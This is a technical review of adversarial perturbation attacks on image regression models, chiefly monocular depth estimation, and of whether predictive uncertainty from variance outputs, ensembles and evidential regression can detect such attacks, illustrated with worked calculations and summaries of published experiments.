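# Adversarial attacks on image regression models and detection by predictive uncertainty

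## Image regression, small perturbations and predictive uncertainty

Image regression models predict one or more continuous values from an image. Some return a single value for the whole image, such as the number of people in a crowd or the angle at which a car should steer. Pose estimation models return a few coordinates and angles for a body, an object or the camera. Others return values for every pixel. Optical flow models, for example, estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, assembled eight datasets with one value per image, for tasks that include counting cells in a microscope image and estimating the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound frame.

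Like other neural networks, regression models can give badly wrong outputs when someone deliberately chooses changes to the pixels that are too small to notice. These changes are called adversarial perturbations. Many regression models also return a predictive uncertainty, the spread the model assigns to its own prediction. If that spread grew whenever an attacker had altered the image, a system could discard the prediction or hand control to a person. Only experiments can show whether it grows, and whether the growth indicates an attack or merely an unusual image.

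### Depth from a single image

Monocular depth estimation shows the problem clearly because its outputs are distances, so errors have an obvious physical meaning. The model takes one colour image and predicts the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. An image of 640 by 480 pixels gives 307,200 distances, which together form a depth map.

Geometry alone cannot determine depth from a single image. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) points out that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image, and that a normal room and a dollhouse can look alike. A network can still estimate depth by learning statistical cues such as perspective, the usual size of objects and their position in the frame. The training data pairs images with depths measured by a sensor, and an optimiser adjusts the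 network's weights to reduce a loss, often the mean absolute or mean squared difference between predicted and measured depth. The two most common datasets in this field are NYU Depth v2, which covers 464 indoor scenes, and KITTI, which was recorded from a moving car.

*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) distinguishes metric models, which predict depth in real units such as metres, from relative models, which predict it only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. It also reports that early networks trained on indoor scenes failed on driving scenes and vice versa, while current depth foundation models, trained on tens of millions of images, work far better on images unlike those in any single training set.

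### Error without a boundary

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label, so researchers can count successes. A regression model predicts a continuous value, so there is no clear boundary between a successful attack and a failed one. Changing a predicted distance from 20 metres to 20.1 does no harm, but changing it to 60 could cause a crash, and any value in between is possible. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) suggest in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* that the lack of a clear boundary is probably why most research on adversarial attacks has focused on classification.

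So an attack on a regression model succeeds by degree, and the degree depends on the error measure. Two measures are standard for depth. With dᵢ for the true depth at pixel i, d̂ᵢ for the predicted depth and n for the number of pixels, they are:

Absolute relative error = (1/n) Σ |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| / dᵢ

Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √( (1/n) Σ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)² )

Take a depth map of only three pixels, with invented predictions before and after an attack.

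| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Absolute relative error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth | 2 m | 5 m | 10 m | | |
| Prediction, clean image | 2.2 m | 5 m | 9 m | 0.067 | 0.59 m |
| Prediction, attacked image | 4 m | 6 m | 10 m | 0.40 | 1.29 m |

On the attacked image, the relative errors are 2/2, 1/5 and 0, which average 0.40. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.67, so the RMSE is 1.29 metres. The attack multiplied the relative error by six but the RMSE by only a little over two, because it added error on a nearby surface, where two metres is a large fraction of the distance. The clean row shows that the model was already wrong before the attack, so only the increase in error is due to it.

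Eigen and colleagues found that correcting only the average log depth of each prediction cut their network's error in log space from 0.28 to 0.22, so a good part of ordinary depth error is error in overall scale. They therefore added a scale-invariant error, which ignores any constant factor. If an attack doubled every depth in a perfect prediction, the absolute relative error would rise to 1.0, while the scale-invariant error would stay at zero. Such an attack would be serious for a braking system but would hardly matter to software that only needs to know which object is in front.

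Robustness here refers to the worst error an attacker can cause, rather than the average error. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) defines an adversarial risk along these lines, letting an adversary replace each input with the most damaging point in an allowed set around it. Every reported attack depends on how this set is chosen.

### Budgets and attack methods

Researchers usually limit an attack with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. They state it on a scale from 0 to 1 or in units of 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, and their ε values are not comparable with per-pixel ones.

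The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, spends the whole budget in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for classifiers, and it carries over to regression with a change of loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, f(x) the predicted depth map, y the true one and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so a pixel value goes up by ε if raising it increases the loss and down by ε if lowering it does. Each change is tiny, but hundreds of thousands of them together raise the loss, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

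FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image, and the gradient may look quite different a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, measures it again after every small step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back to its edge. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) gives typical settings for depth estimation of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, with the mean absolute depth difference as the loss. Four steps in one direction reach the limit ε, which leaves six for corrections. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM, but it doesn't test every perturbation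 within the limit, so a model that withstands it may still fail on others.

Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which push the prediction away from the truth in any direction. A targeted attack pushes it towards a value the attacker chooses. The attacker replaces y with that value and decreases the loss instead of increasing it, so the plus sign becomes a minus. In depth estimation, the attacker can target a single object. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) build a target map that equals a chosen depth (100 metres in their experiments) inside the outline of one object, such as a car, and the true depth everywhere else. RMSE over the whole image can stay modest even when the object's predicted depth is badly wrong, so they measure these attacks by the mean predicted depth inside the outline.

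A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. The attacker computes it once, from a collection of images, and adds it to whatever the camera records later. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, note that the attack itself then takes little computation, since it needs no new optimisation.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which FGSM and PGD both require. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the model with chosen images and observe its outputs, or craft the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. An attacker with white-box access to a depth network may still attack only its depths and leave its uncertainty output alone, and most of the simpler detection tests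 assume this. An adaptive attack targets the uncertainty as well.

Some attacks do not fit a per-pixel budget. For example, in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light onto a real object, so the perturbation was limited by what the projector could produce.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

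The spread around a prediction can have two sources. One, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training images would not remove it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of a photograph of a featureless wall. The image does not determine the distance to the wall, so a good depth model should return a wide spread for it, and a narrow one for a textured corridor with strong vanishing lines. A network can learn to output this spread as a second value beside each depth, using only the usual depth labels and a suitable loss.

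Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well. Their predictions tend to agree on similar images but may disagree on others, and the disagreement shrinks as the training data grow. A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how far apart the predictions of several separately trained networks are. Monte Carlo dropout measures the spread of repeated predictions from one network, with units randomly silenced each time. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) proposed evidential regression in *Deep Evidential Regression*. It avoids repeated predictions by having a single network output the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of its prediction.

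Kendall and Gal argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify images unlike the training data, and that epistemic uncertainty can. This is the reason for using epistemic uncertainty to look for attacks, but it does not guarantee that attacks will be detected. An attacked image differs from a familiar one by a few brightness levels per pixel, and the members of an ensemble may well predict the same wrong depth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that covers the same decomposition, warns that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only approximate the true values.

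### From an uncertainty map to a detector

A depth model with uncertainty returns a depth and an uncertainty for every pixel. To use the uncertainty as an alarm, the operator first averages it over all pixels, which gives one score per image. Amini and colleagues average the entropy, a measure of spread that rises with the variance for a bell-shaped distribution. The operator then computes the scores of a set of clean images that the model did not train on and picks a threshold, for example the value that 95% of the scores stay below. Any later image that scores above the threshold sets off the alarm. Gustafsson and colleagues call the same rule selective prediction, where the model gives an answer only when its uncertainty is at or below the threshold.

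The detector's threshold is set so that it raises a false alarm on about 5% of clean images, as long as future images resemble the ones used to set it. For a camera that takes ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Someone has to choose the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Suppose four clean images score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, and four attacked ones score 0.14, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The attacked image scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. With the threshold at 0.20, this detector misses one of the four attacks and wrongly rejects one of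 the four clean images, which is probably too many errors for use in a car.

Averaging uncertainty over the whole image can hide an attack on a small region. If an attack moves one car that fills 2% of the image, and the uncertainty on those pixels rises tenfold while the rest stays level, the score for the image rises by only 18%. That increase can easily be lost in the ordinary variation between scenes. A detector could use the highest values in the map instead of the mean, but it would then also react to every difficult window and object edge.

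### Three separate questions

Claims that uncertainty "detects" adversarial attacks can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

Average predictive uncertainty over the same images may not rise after an attack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that attacks lowered the entropy of CLIP's predictions on most of 16 datasets, so the model was wrong and more confident than before. CLIP classifies images by matching them with text, and a regression model may behave differently, but the result shows that a rise in uncertainty cannot be assumed.

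A rise in average uncertainty under attack is not enough to separate attacked images from clean ones. Scenes vary greatly in difficulty, so a clean image of a cluttered room can have higher uncertainty than an attacked image of a corridor. In operation, no clean version of an incoming image is available for comparison, so its uncertainty has to be judged against that of all other images. The AUROC and the false-alarm rate measure how well this works, whereas a plot of mean uncertainty against ε shows only the change in the average. A consistent fall in uncertainty would be as useful as a rise, provided the operator knew about it in advance and set the alarm for low values.

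Predictive uncertainty may not separate attacked images from naturally shifted ones. Natural distribution shift is any difference between training and test images that nobody designed to fool the model, such as a new city, fog, or another camera. Gustafsson and colleagues, for example, train a model on satellite images from some African countries and test it on others. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to rise on such images too. If clean images score around 0.2, and both attacked images and photographs taken in snow score around 0.4, the detector may separate attacked from clean images almost perfectly and still be at chance between attacked images and snow. Amini and colleagues introduce their attack experiment as "the extreme case of OOD detection", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data. On that view, an attacked image is simply a very unfamiliar one, and a single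 detector can cover both attacks and natural shift.

A single uncertainty score is enough for a robot that stops whenever its depth estimate is doubtful, whatever the cause. But because snow and an attacker can both raise the score, a high value does not help an operator decide whether to collect more winter images or look for an attacker.

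## What the mathematics predicts for outputs and uncertainty

Near a given image, a depth network's gradient approximately determines how its output changes, and therefore how large an error an attacker can cause with a perturbation of a given size. The same calculation applies to uncertainty, because the network computes its predicted variance from the same pixels as its predicted depth, so a perturbation can change both.

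### How far a small perturbation can move a depth

Let f(x) be the predicted depth at one pixel, and let gⱼ be its derivative with respect to the j-th input value. A perturbation adds a small amount δⱼ to each input value. To first order, the new prediction is:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ gⱼ δⱼ

Under a per-pixel budget, each δⱼ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every δⱼ equals ε times the sign of gⱼ, because every term then adds ε|gⱼ| and nothing cancels:

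largest shift ≈ ε Σ |gⱼ|

The depth network of Amini and colleagues takes images of 160 by 128 pixels with three colour channels, or 61,440 input values. Suppose the predicted depth has a gradient of magnitude 0.0005 m with respect to each input value, so that raising one value from 0 to 1 would change the depth by half a millimetre. Changing one value by 2/255 then changes the depth by about 4 micrometres. But the absolute gradients add up to 30.7 m, so an attacker who changes every value by ε = 2/255 can move the depth by 0.24 m.

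Random noise of the same size changes the predicted depth far less. If a coin toss decides the sign of each δⱼ, the typical shift is ε √(Σ gⱼ²), or about 1 mm. The attack is stronger by a factor of √61,440, roughly 248, assuming equal gradients everywhere. If only 100 input values affected the depth, all equally, the factor would be 10.

A larger image is not necessarily easier to attack. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many input values, but if each has a quarter of the influence, the sum of absolute gradients stays the same and only the effect of random noise shrinks.

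An attack on the mean depth uses one perturbation to change the predicted depth at all 20,480 pixels of the depth map, and the gradients of those pixels differ. The gradient of the mean depth is the average of the pixel gradients, so entries with opposite signs cancel. The attack therefore cannot shift the mean depth by more than the average of the largest shifts possible when each pixel is attacked separately, and it usually shifts it by less. An attack on the predicted depth of one car involves fewer pixels, so fewer gradients conflict.

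The effect of an attack also depends on the choice of loss. The gradient of the squared error at a pixel is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of the depth, so an attack on squared error gives most weight to pixels that are already wrong and pushes their predictions further in the same direction. The gradient is zero where the prediction is exactly right.

Many networks predict a quantity other than depth in metres. Amini and colleagues train theirs on inverse depth, 1/d, which keeps the outputs numerically stable because very distant surfaces get values close to zero. The same shift in inverse depth changes the predicted distance much more for far surfaces than for near ones. If an attack lowers the output by 0.01, the predicted distance rises from 2 m to 2.04 m for a near surface, but from 8 m to about 8.70 m for a farther one.

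The linear estimate holds only while the gradient stays roughly constant. Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt (2023), in *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net*, report errors that allow a rough check. Under FGSM, the error of a depth network rose from 0.01 on clean images to 0.08 at ε = 0.02 and 0.11 at ε = 0.04, where linear growth would have given 0.15. The error of an evidential network rose from 0.02 to 0.07 and then 0.09, where linear growth would have given 0.12. The estimate therefore has the right order of magnitude but is too high at ε = 0.04. It is unclear from these results whether errors under PGD would level off in the same way.

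### Networks that output a variance

The simplest way to get an uncertainty is to have the network output a mean μ and a variance σ² for every pixel and to train it with the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. With y for the true depth, this loss is:

L = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Increasing the variance σ² reduces the error term but increases the logarithm. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the typical squared error on similar images, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

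An attacker can raise this same loss, and the effect on the variance follows from its derivative:

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

While the squared error is below σ², a larger variance increases the loss, so the attack tends to raise the variance. Once the squared error exceeds σ², the sign reverses and a smaller variance increases the loss. Take a true depth of 5 m and a prediction that the attack has already moved to 6 m:

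| Predicted standard deviation σ | Loss L |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 7.53 |
| 0.5 m | 2.23 |
| 1 m | 1.42 |
| 2 m | 1.74 |

If σ is 0.5 m at this point, halving it helps the attacker a great deal, while doubling it weakens the attack. The most damaging attack by this measure produces a wrong depth with a small σ.

The reversal also means that FGSM and PGD can have opposite effects on the variance. If the errors of a well-calibrated network follow a normal distribution, about 68% of its clean pixels have an error smaller than σ. At those pixels, the gradient at the clean image points towards a larger variance, and FGSM uses only that gradient. PGD recomputes the gradient as the error grows, so it can start to push the variance down once the error exceeds σ.

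Some networks use a Laplace distribution instead, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, recommend it for depth data because faulty sensor readings in the training labels then distort the fit less. With scale s, the loss is:

L = log(2s) + |y − μ| / s

The variance is 2s². The derivative of the loss with respect to s is (s − |y − μ|)/s², so the loss rises with s only while s is larger than the absolute error, although Nair and colleagues state that it always rises. Once s is smaller than the error, reducing it further raises the loss, just as a smaller variance does with the normal distribution. The reversal comes slightly earlier here, when the squared error passes half the predicted variance.

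Many attacks ignore the likelihood and raise only the depth error. The variance then plays no part in choosing the perturbation, but it still changes, because the perturbation alters the pixels from which the network computes it. Let hⱼ be the derivative of σ² with respect to input j. If the attack increases the depth, with δⱼ = ε · sign(gⱼ), the variance changes by:

Δσ² ≈ ε Σ hⱼ · sign(gⱼ)

This sum can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how the two gradients align. For example, a network may have learned to predict a larger variance wherever it predicts a larger depth, because distant surfaces are harder to judge. An attack that increases the predicted depth of a wall would then raise the variance, and an attack that decreases it would lower the variance. If an attack increased the predicted depth at half the pixels and decreased it at the other half, the average variance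 over the image might hardly change.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble has M networks, and each returns a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Monte Carlo dropout gives the same quantities from M passes through one network. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, μ̄, and its total variance has two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The mean of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues use the same decomposition for a network with several subnetworks, but divide the sum of squared deviations of the means by M − 1 instead of M. Their depth model has two subnetworks, so this doubles the epistemic estimate.

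Under attack, the mean of the variances behaves like the variance of a single network. The variance of the means is different, because it depends on whether the members move together. If the perturbation shifts the prediction of member m by sₘ, the epistemic variance becomes:

Var(μ + s) = Var(μ) + 2 Cov(μ, s) + Var(s)

For example, five ensemble members that initially predict 5.1, 4.8, 5.2, 4.8 and 5.1 m have a mean of 5 m and a variance of 0.028 m². If the attack moves all five predictions by 2 m, both new terms are zero. The ensemble's error grows by 2 m, but its epistemic uncertainty does not change.

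If the attack instead shifts the members' predictions by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, the average shift is still 2 m, and the predictions become 5.1, 5.8, 7.2, 7.8 and 9.1 m. The shifts have a variance of 2 m² and are uncorrelated with the initial predictions, so the epistemic variance rises from 0.028 to 2.028 m². An alarm based on disagreement would probably detect this attack, but it would certainly miss the one that shifts every prediction by 2 m.

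Disagreement can also shrink, because the covariance may be negative. Suppose the members start at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 m, with a variance of 0.5 m², and the attack brings all of them to 7 m. Lower predictions move further, so the covariance term is −1 m². The variance of the shifts is 0.5 m², so the variance after the attack is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0 m². A targeted attack pushes the ensemble towards this outcome because it draws every member to the same chosen depth.

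The result also depends on which network the attacker used to compute the perturbation. If the attacker used only one of five ensemble members, and that member's prediction shifts by 2 m while the others stay unchanged, the average shifts by 0.4 m and the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.8 m, twice the shift in the average. Whether the other predictions stay unchanged depends on how well perturbations transfer between networks.

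Dropout passes share one set of trained weights. Baumann and colleagues note that these passes explore only the neighbourhood of a single solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. Dropout passes may well therefore respond to a perturbation more uniformly than ensemble members, so that their predictions differ less for the same error.

### Evidential regression

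Evidential regression has no members that could disagree. In its distribution over the mean and variance of each depth, the variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and the mean μ follows a normal distribution centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. The network outputs γ, ν, α and β for every pixel, and three quantities follow from them:

prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

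epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

In ordinary statistics, ν would be the number of observations. The average of ν measurements with variance σ² has variance σ²/ν, so more measurements reduce uncertainty about the mean. Amini and colleagues use the term "virtual observations" in this sense. But the network computes ν from the pixels, just as it computes the depth, and doesn't count the training images that resemble its input. A perturbation can therefore change ν.

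For small changes, the relative change in epistemic variance is:

Δβ/β − Δν/ν − Δα/(α − 1)

With ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 1, the epistemic variance is 0.25 m². If an attack changes the predicted depth γ by 2 m and also doubles ν, the epistemic variance falls to 0.125 m². If ν drops to 0.5 instead, the variance rises to 1 m². The three formulas don't require ν to fall when γ changes.

Such a tie could only come from training. Amini and colleagues minimise a loss with two terms, the negative log-likelihood of the true depth and a penalty on evidence where the prediction is wrong:

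L = −log St(y; γ, w², 2α) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

St is the density of a Student-t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, which is a bell curve with heavy tails. Its width w satisfies w² = β(1 + ν)/(να), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the penalty lowers ν where the error is large, which raises the epistemic variance there. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the model is overconfident.

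An attacker who raises this loss reverses that effect. The derivative of the penalty with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|, so a larger ν increases the penalty wherever there is an error. A larger ν also increases the likelihood term of the loss once the absolute error exceeds w, because it makes the distribution narrower. At pixels where the attack has already caused a large error, raising either term therefore pushes the model towards more virtual observations and less epistemic uncertainty.

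### Whether evidential uncertainty measures what it claims to

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, object that the training data cannot determine ν at all. The likelihood depends on β and ν only through the width w. For any given α, every combination of β and ν with the same w fits the data equally well. With α = 2 and w² = 1 m², for example:

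| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 m² | 0.18 m² |
| 1 | 1 | 1 m² | 1 m² |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 m² | 1.82 m² |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 m² | 1.98 m² |

In all four rows, the two variances add up to 2 m² and the likelihood is the same, so the data can determine the total variance but not how it divides into noise and ignorance.

The penalty does not solve this, because it decreases as ν decreases, and β can shrink along with ν to keep the width constant. Meinert and colleagues show that the optimiser can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving ν towards zero, whatever the data. If training reached that limit everywhere, ν would carry no information.

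In practice training stops earlier, and Meinert and colleagues studied the value ν has reached by then. They repeated a test by Amini and colleagues, training 50 small networks from different starting weights on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, for x between −4 and 4, with added noise of standard deviation 3. The gradient for ν is proportional to the remaining error, so ν fell fastest where the fit was still poor, and the errors of the first few epochs largely determined how low it ended up. The epistemic uncertainty thus depends on how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, although the true value was 3 throughout, while the width w came out close to 3.

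They also explain that ν does not collapse at once in evidential regression because ν, α and β jointly determine the width, which slows ν's fall. When they attached a similar penalty to other likelihoods, optimisers drove ν to zero within machine precision.

Meinert and colleagues then retrained the depth model on NYU Depth v2 with the original code and compared uncertainty measures by discarding the most uncertain pixels and checking the error of the rest. The evidential epistemic uncertainty performed almost exactly like the width w, while 1/√ν, which uses only ν, was less helpful. The match with w may arise because, when ν is small, the epistemic variance is close to w²α/(α − 1), which is roughly proportional to w² as long as α varies little. On this evidence, an evidential depth model behaves much like a network with an ordinary variance output, and the predictions for a variance output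 under attack probably apply to it too.

Before Amini and colleagues published their paper, a reviewer raised a related criticism, suggesting that the penalty mixes the two kinds of uncertainty because noisy data also produce large errors. In reply, they divided the error by the predicted spread before applying the penalty, and reported that the two kinds then separated on a synthetic dataset with very noisy data in the middle. Meinert and colleagues proposed much the same change, dividing by w, and found that it removed more of the noise from the epistemic estimate on data with uneven noise, but they say it does not resolve the underlying ambiguity.

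*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) describes a different problem. When an evidential model is highly uncertain about some training samples, the gradient falls to zero and the model stops learning from them. The paper adds a regularisation term to restore the gradient. Without this term, high uncertainty may only mean that training stalled on those samples.

Meinert and colleagues nevertheless defend the method for some uses. Epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so there is no true value to compare an estimate with. The exact number also matters little if a system uses the uncertainty only to reject a prediction and call a person. For that purpose, they consider a heuristic that needs no unusual images for training "still highly valuable".

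This defence holds at least partly for an attack detector. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an uncertainty that is wrong by a constant factor would detect attacks just as well. But the learning-speed explanation applies only to the images used in training. The network did not train on the attacked image, so its value of ν for that image is an extrapolation. Neither the Bayesian derivation nor learning speed gives a reason to expect that value to be low.

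### The argument that attacked images lie off the data manifold

Attacks should raise uncertainty whatever the estimator, according to a general argument that Malinin and Gales (2018) set out for classifiers in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, building on earlier work by Smith and Gal. Almost every array of pixel values looks like noise. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all arrays, and the training images come from one part of it. A small perturbation will probably take an image off this surface. The classifier's decision boundaries extend into the surrounding space, where no training image has fixed their position, so an image may be much closer to a boundary in a direction off the manifold than in one along it. If the model's uncertainty were high everywhere outside its training domain, on the manifold or off it, that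 would make such attacks detectable.

Malinin and Gales allow for one exception. Some perturbations may lead to another natural image that the model gets wrong. No method can rule this out, since any model with a nonzero error rate gets some natural images wrong.

A regression model has no decision boundaries, but the same argument applies to its gradient. Part of the gradient points along the manifold, towards other natural images. The training data constrain this part because they include depths for similar scenes. The rest points off the manifold, where no labels exist. If we assume for illustration that the manifold has 1,000 dimensions at a given image, a random direction in the space of 61,440 input values would have on average only 1.6% of its squared length along the manifold. The training data therefore contain no information about most of the directions open to an attacker.

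This makes it plausible that attacks leave the manifold, but distance from the manifold is not enough to identify an attack. Random noise of ±2/255 takes an image about as far off the manifold as an attack with the same per-pixel limit, yet in the earlier example the noise changes the predicted depth by only 1 mm, while the attack changes it by 24 cm. A detector that responded only to this distance would also flag images from a slightly noisy camera.

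The argument also depends on uncertainty rising off the manifold. There is some reason to expect this of an ensemble, since its members may agree along the manifold and still have quite different gradients off it. In the most favourable case for the defender, the gradients of five members are entirely unrelated, with random normal entries that average 0.0005 m in absolute value. The budget is still 2/255.

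If the attacker computes the perturbation on one ensemble member, that member's prediction shifts by 0.24 m and the others' by about 1 mm. The ensemble's average shifts by 5 cm, and the standard deviation of the shifts is about 10 cm. Disagreement clearly rises, as the off-manifold argument predicts.

If the attacker instead uses the average gradient of all five members, the ensemble's prediction shifts by about 11 cm, because averaging unrelated gradients reduces their typical size by a factor of √5. Each member contributes equally to the average, and the random differences between members almost cancel over 61,440 input values. Every member therefore shifts by about 11 cm, and the shifts differ by only about 1 mm. The attack has less than half the effect it would have on a single network, but it hardly changes the members' disagreement. So different gradients off the manifold are not enough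 to expose an attacker with white-box access to the whole ensemble. This calculation is linear, and with larger budgets the curvature of each network could make the members' predictions diverge.

The argument supports even weaker predictions for a network that outputs its own variance. The variance is an output like the depth, and training data constrain its gradient off the manifold just as little, so it may rise or fall there. The same is true of ν in an evidential model. Amini and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that their method "provides no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but they point to experiments in which the uncertainty did rise.

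Malinin and Gales train networks to give high uncertainty instead of relying on it to rise by itself. They use Prior Networks, classifiers that output a distribution over class probabilities, and train them to return a wide distribution on images from another dataset. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), they also attack the network during training and teach it to return the correct class with high uncertainty on the attacked images. Any high uncertainty on later attacks is at least partly a learned response to similar attacks during training.

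In 2018, Malinin and Gales attacked an ordinary classifier, Monte Carlo dropout and a Prior Network that had not been trained on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Under attacks with ten gradient steps, the AUROC for detection fell below 0.5 for all three, meaning that they tended to be more certain about attacked images than clean ones, although the perturbations should have moved the images off the data manifold. Malinin and Gales suggest flagging inputs whose uncertainty is either unusually high or unusually low. After the Prior Network was trained on FGSM examples, at most 15% of the attacks both changed its prediction and escaped detection, compared with more than 90% for the ordinary classifier and dropout.

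These results count against the claim that leaving the manifold is enough to raise uncertainty, but they do not apply directly to depth regression. A classifier derives its label and its confidence from the same class scores, so an attack that keeps raising the score of a wrong class also makes the classifier more confident. A regression network can output a very wrong depth without any change in its variance. Its error and confidence increase together in a similar way only if the attacker raises a likelihood loss, because narrowing the spread around a wrong depth increases that loss.

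Malinin and Gales (2019) give another reason to expect detection. An undetected attack must change the prediction while leaving every measure of uncertainty unchanged, and fewer perturbations do both. For depth maps, however, many such perturbations remain. Holding the uncertainty fixed at all 20,480 pixels puts 20,480 linear conditions on 61,440 input values, which leaves two thirds of the dimensions free. If the gradients of depth and uncertainty were unrelated, and the budget limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, an attacker could still achieve about 82% of the original shift in one pixel's depth. The shift would probably be smaller than that, because depth and uncertainty outputs usually share most of their layers and their gradients therefore probably overlap.

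## Experiments on how far an attack can move the output

To first order, the shift in a predicted depth is proportional to the attack budget, but its size in metres has to be measured on trained networks. Experiments from 2018 to 2020 attacked convolutional networks trained on one dataset, usually KITTI. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 attack small depth heads on top of large pretrained vision models. Both groups report errors in depth rather than changes in uncertainty, so they show how large the errors are that a detector would have to catch.

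### Moving a whole scene

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked depth networks on 200 driving scenes from KITTI. Most of their attacks were on Monodepth2, a network that learned from images taken by pairs of side-by-side cameras and predicts depth in metres. For each image they chose a complete target depth map, such as the network's own prediction with every distance reduced by 10%. They then searched for a perturbation v that makes the network return this map. With t for the target depth at a pixel, the search minimises the average over all pixels of:

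|f(x + v) − t| / t

The search takes 500 gradient steps and keeps every entry of v between −ε and ε. It took about 12 seconds per image on one graphics card. The four budgets ranged from 0.002 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest is about 5/255. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the images in each pair were the same. In 20 of the pairs, one image contained a perturbation with the largest budget, and on average people noticed a difference in only one of those 20.

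Dense Adversarial Generation, an existing attack on semantic segmentation (the task of assigning a class to every pixel), worked less well on depth. It pulls the output towards the target and pushes it away from the original prediction. In segmentation these two aims agree because class probabilities add up to one, so whatever the original class loses goes to the others. Depth has no such constraint, so the aims can conflict. Suppose the original prediction is 10 m, the target is 11 m, and both terms use squared differences. For a prediction p, the attack then minimises (p − 11)² − (p − 10)² = 21 − 2p. This keeps falling as p grows, so the attack drives the depth past 11 m for as long as the budget allows. Wong and colleagues dropped the term that pushes away from the original prediction and got consistently lower errors.

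The four main targets placed the scene 5% or 10% closer or farther away. At ε = 0.02, the predictions came within about 0.5% of each target. These errors are relative to the target, not the true depth. If the network originally placed a car at 20 m and the target was 18 m, the attacked prediction would be within about 9 cm of 18 m.

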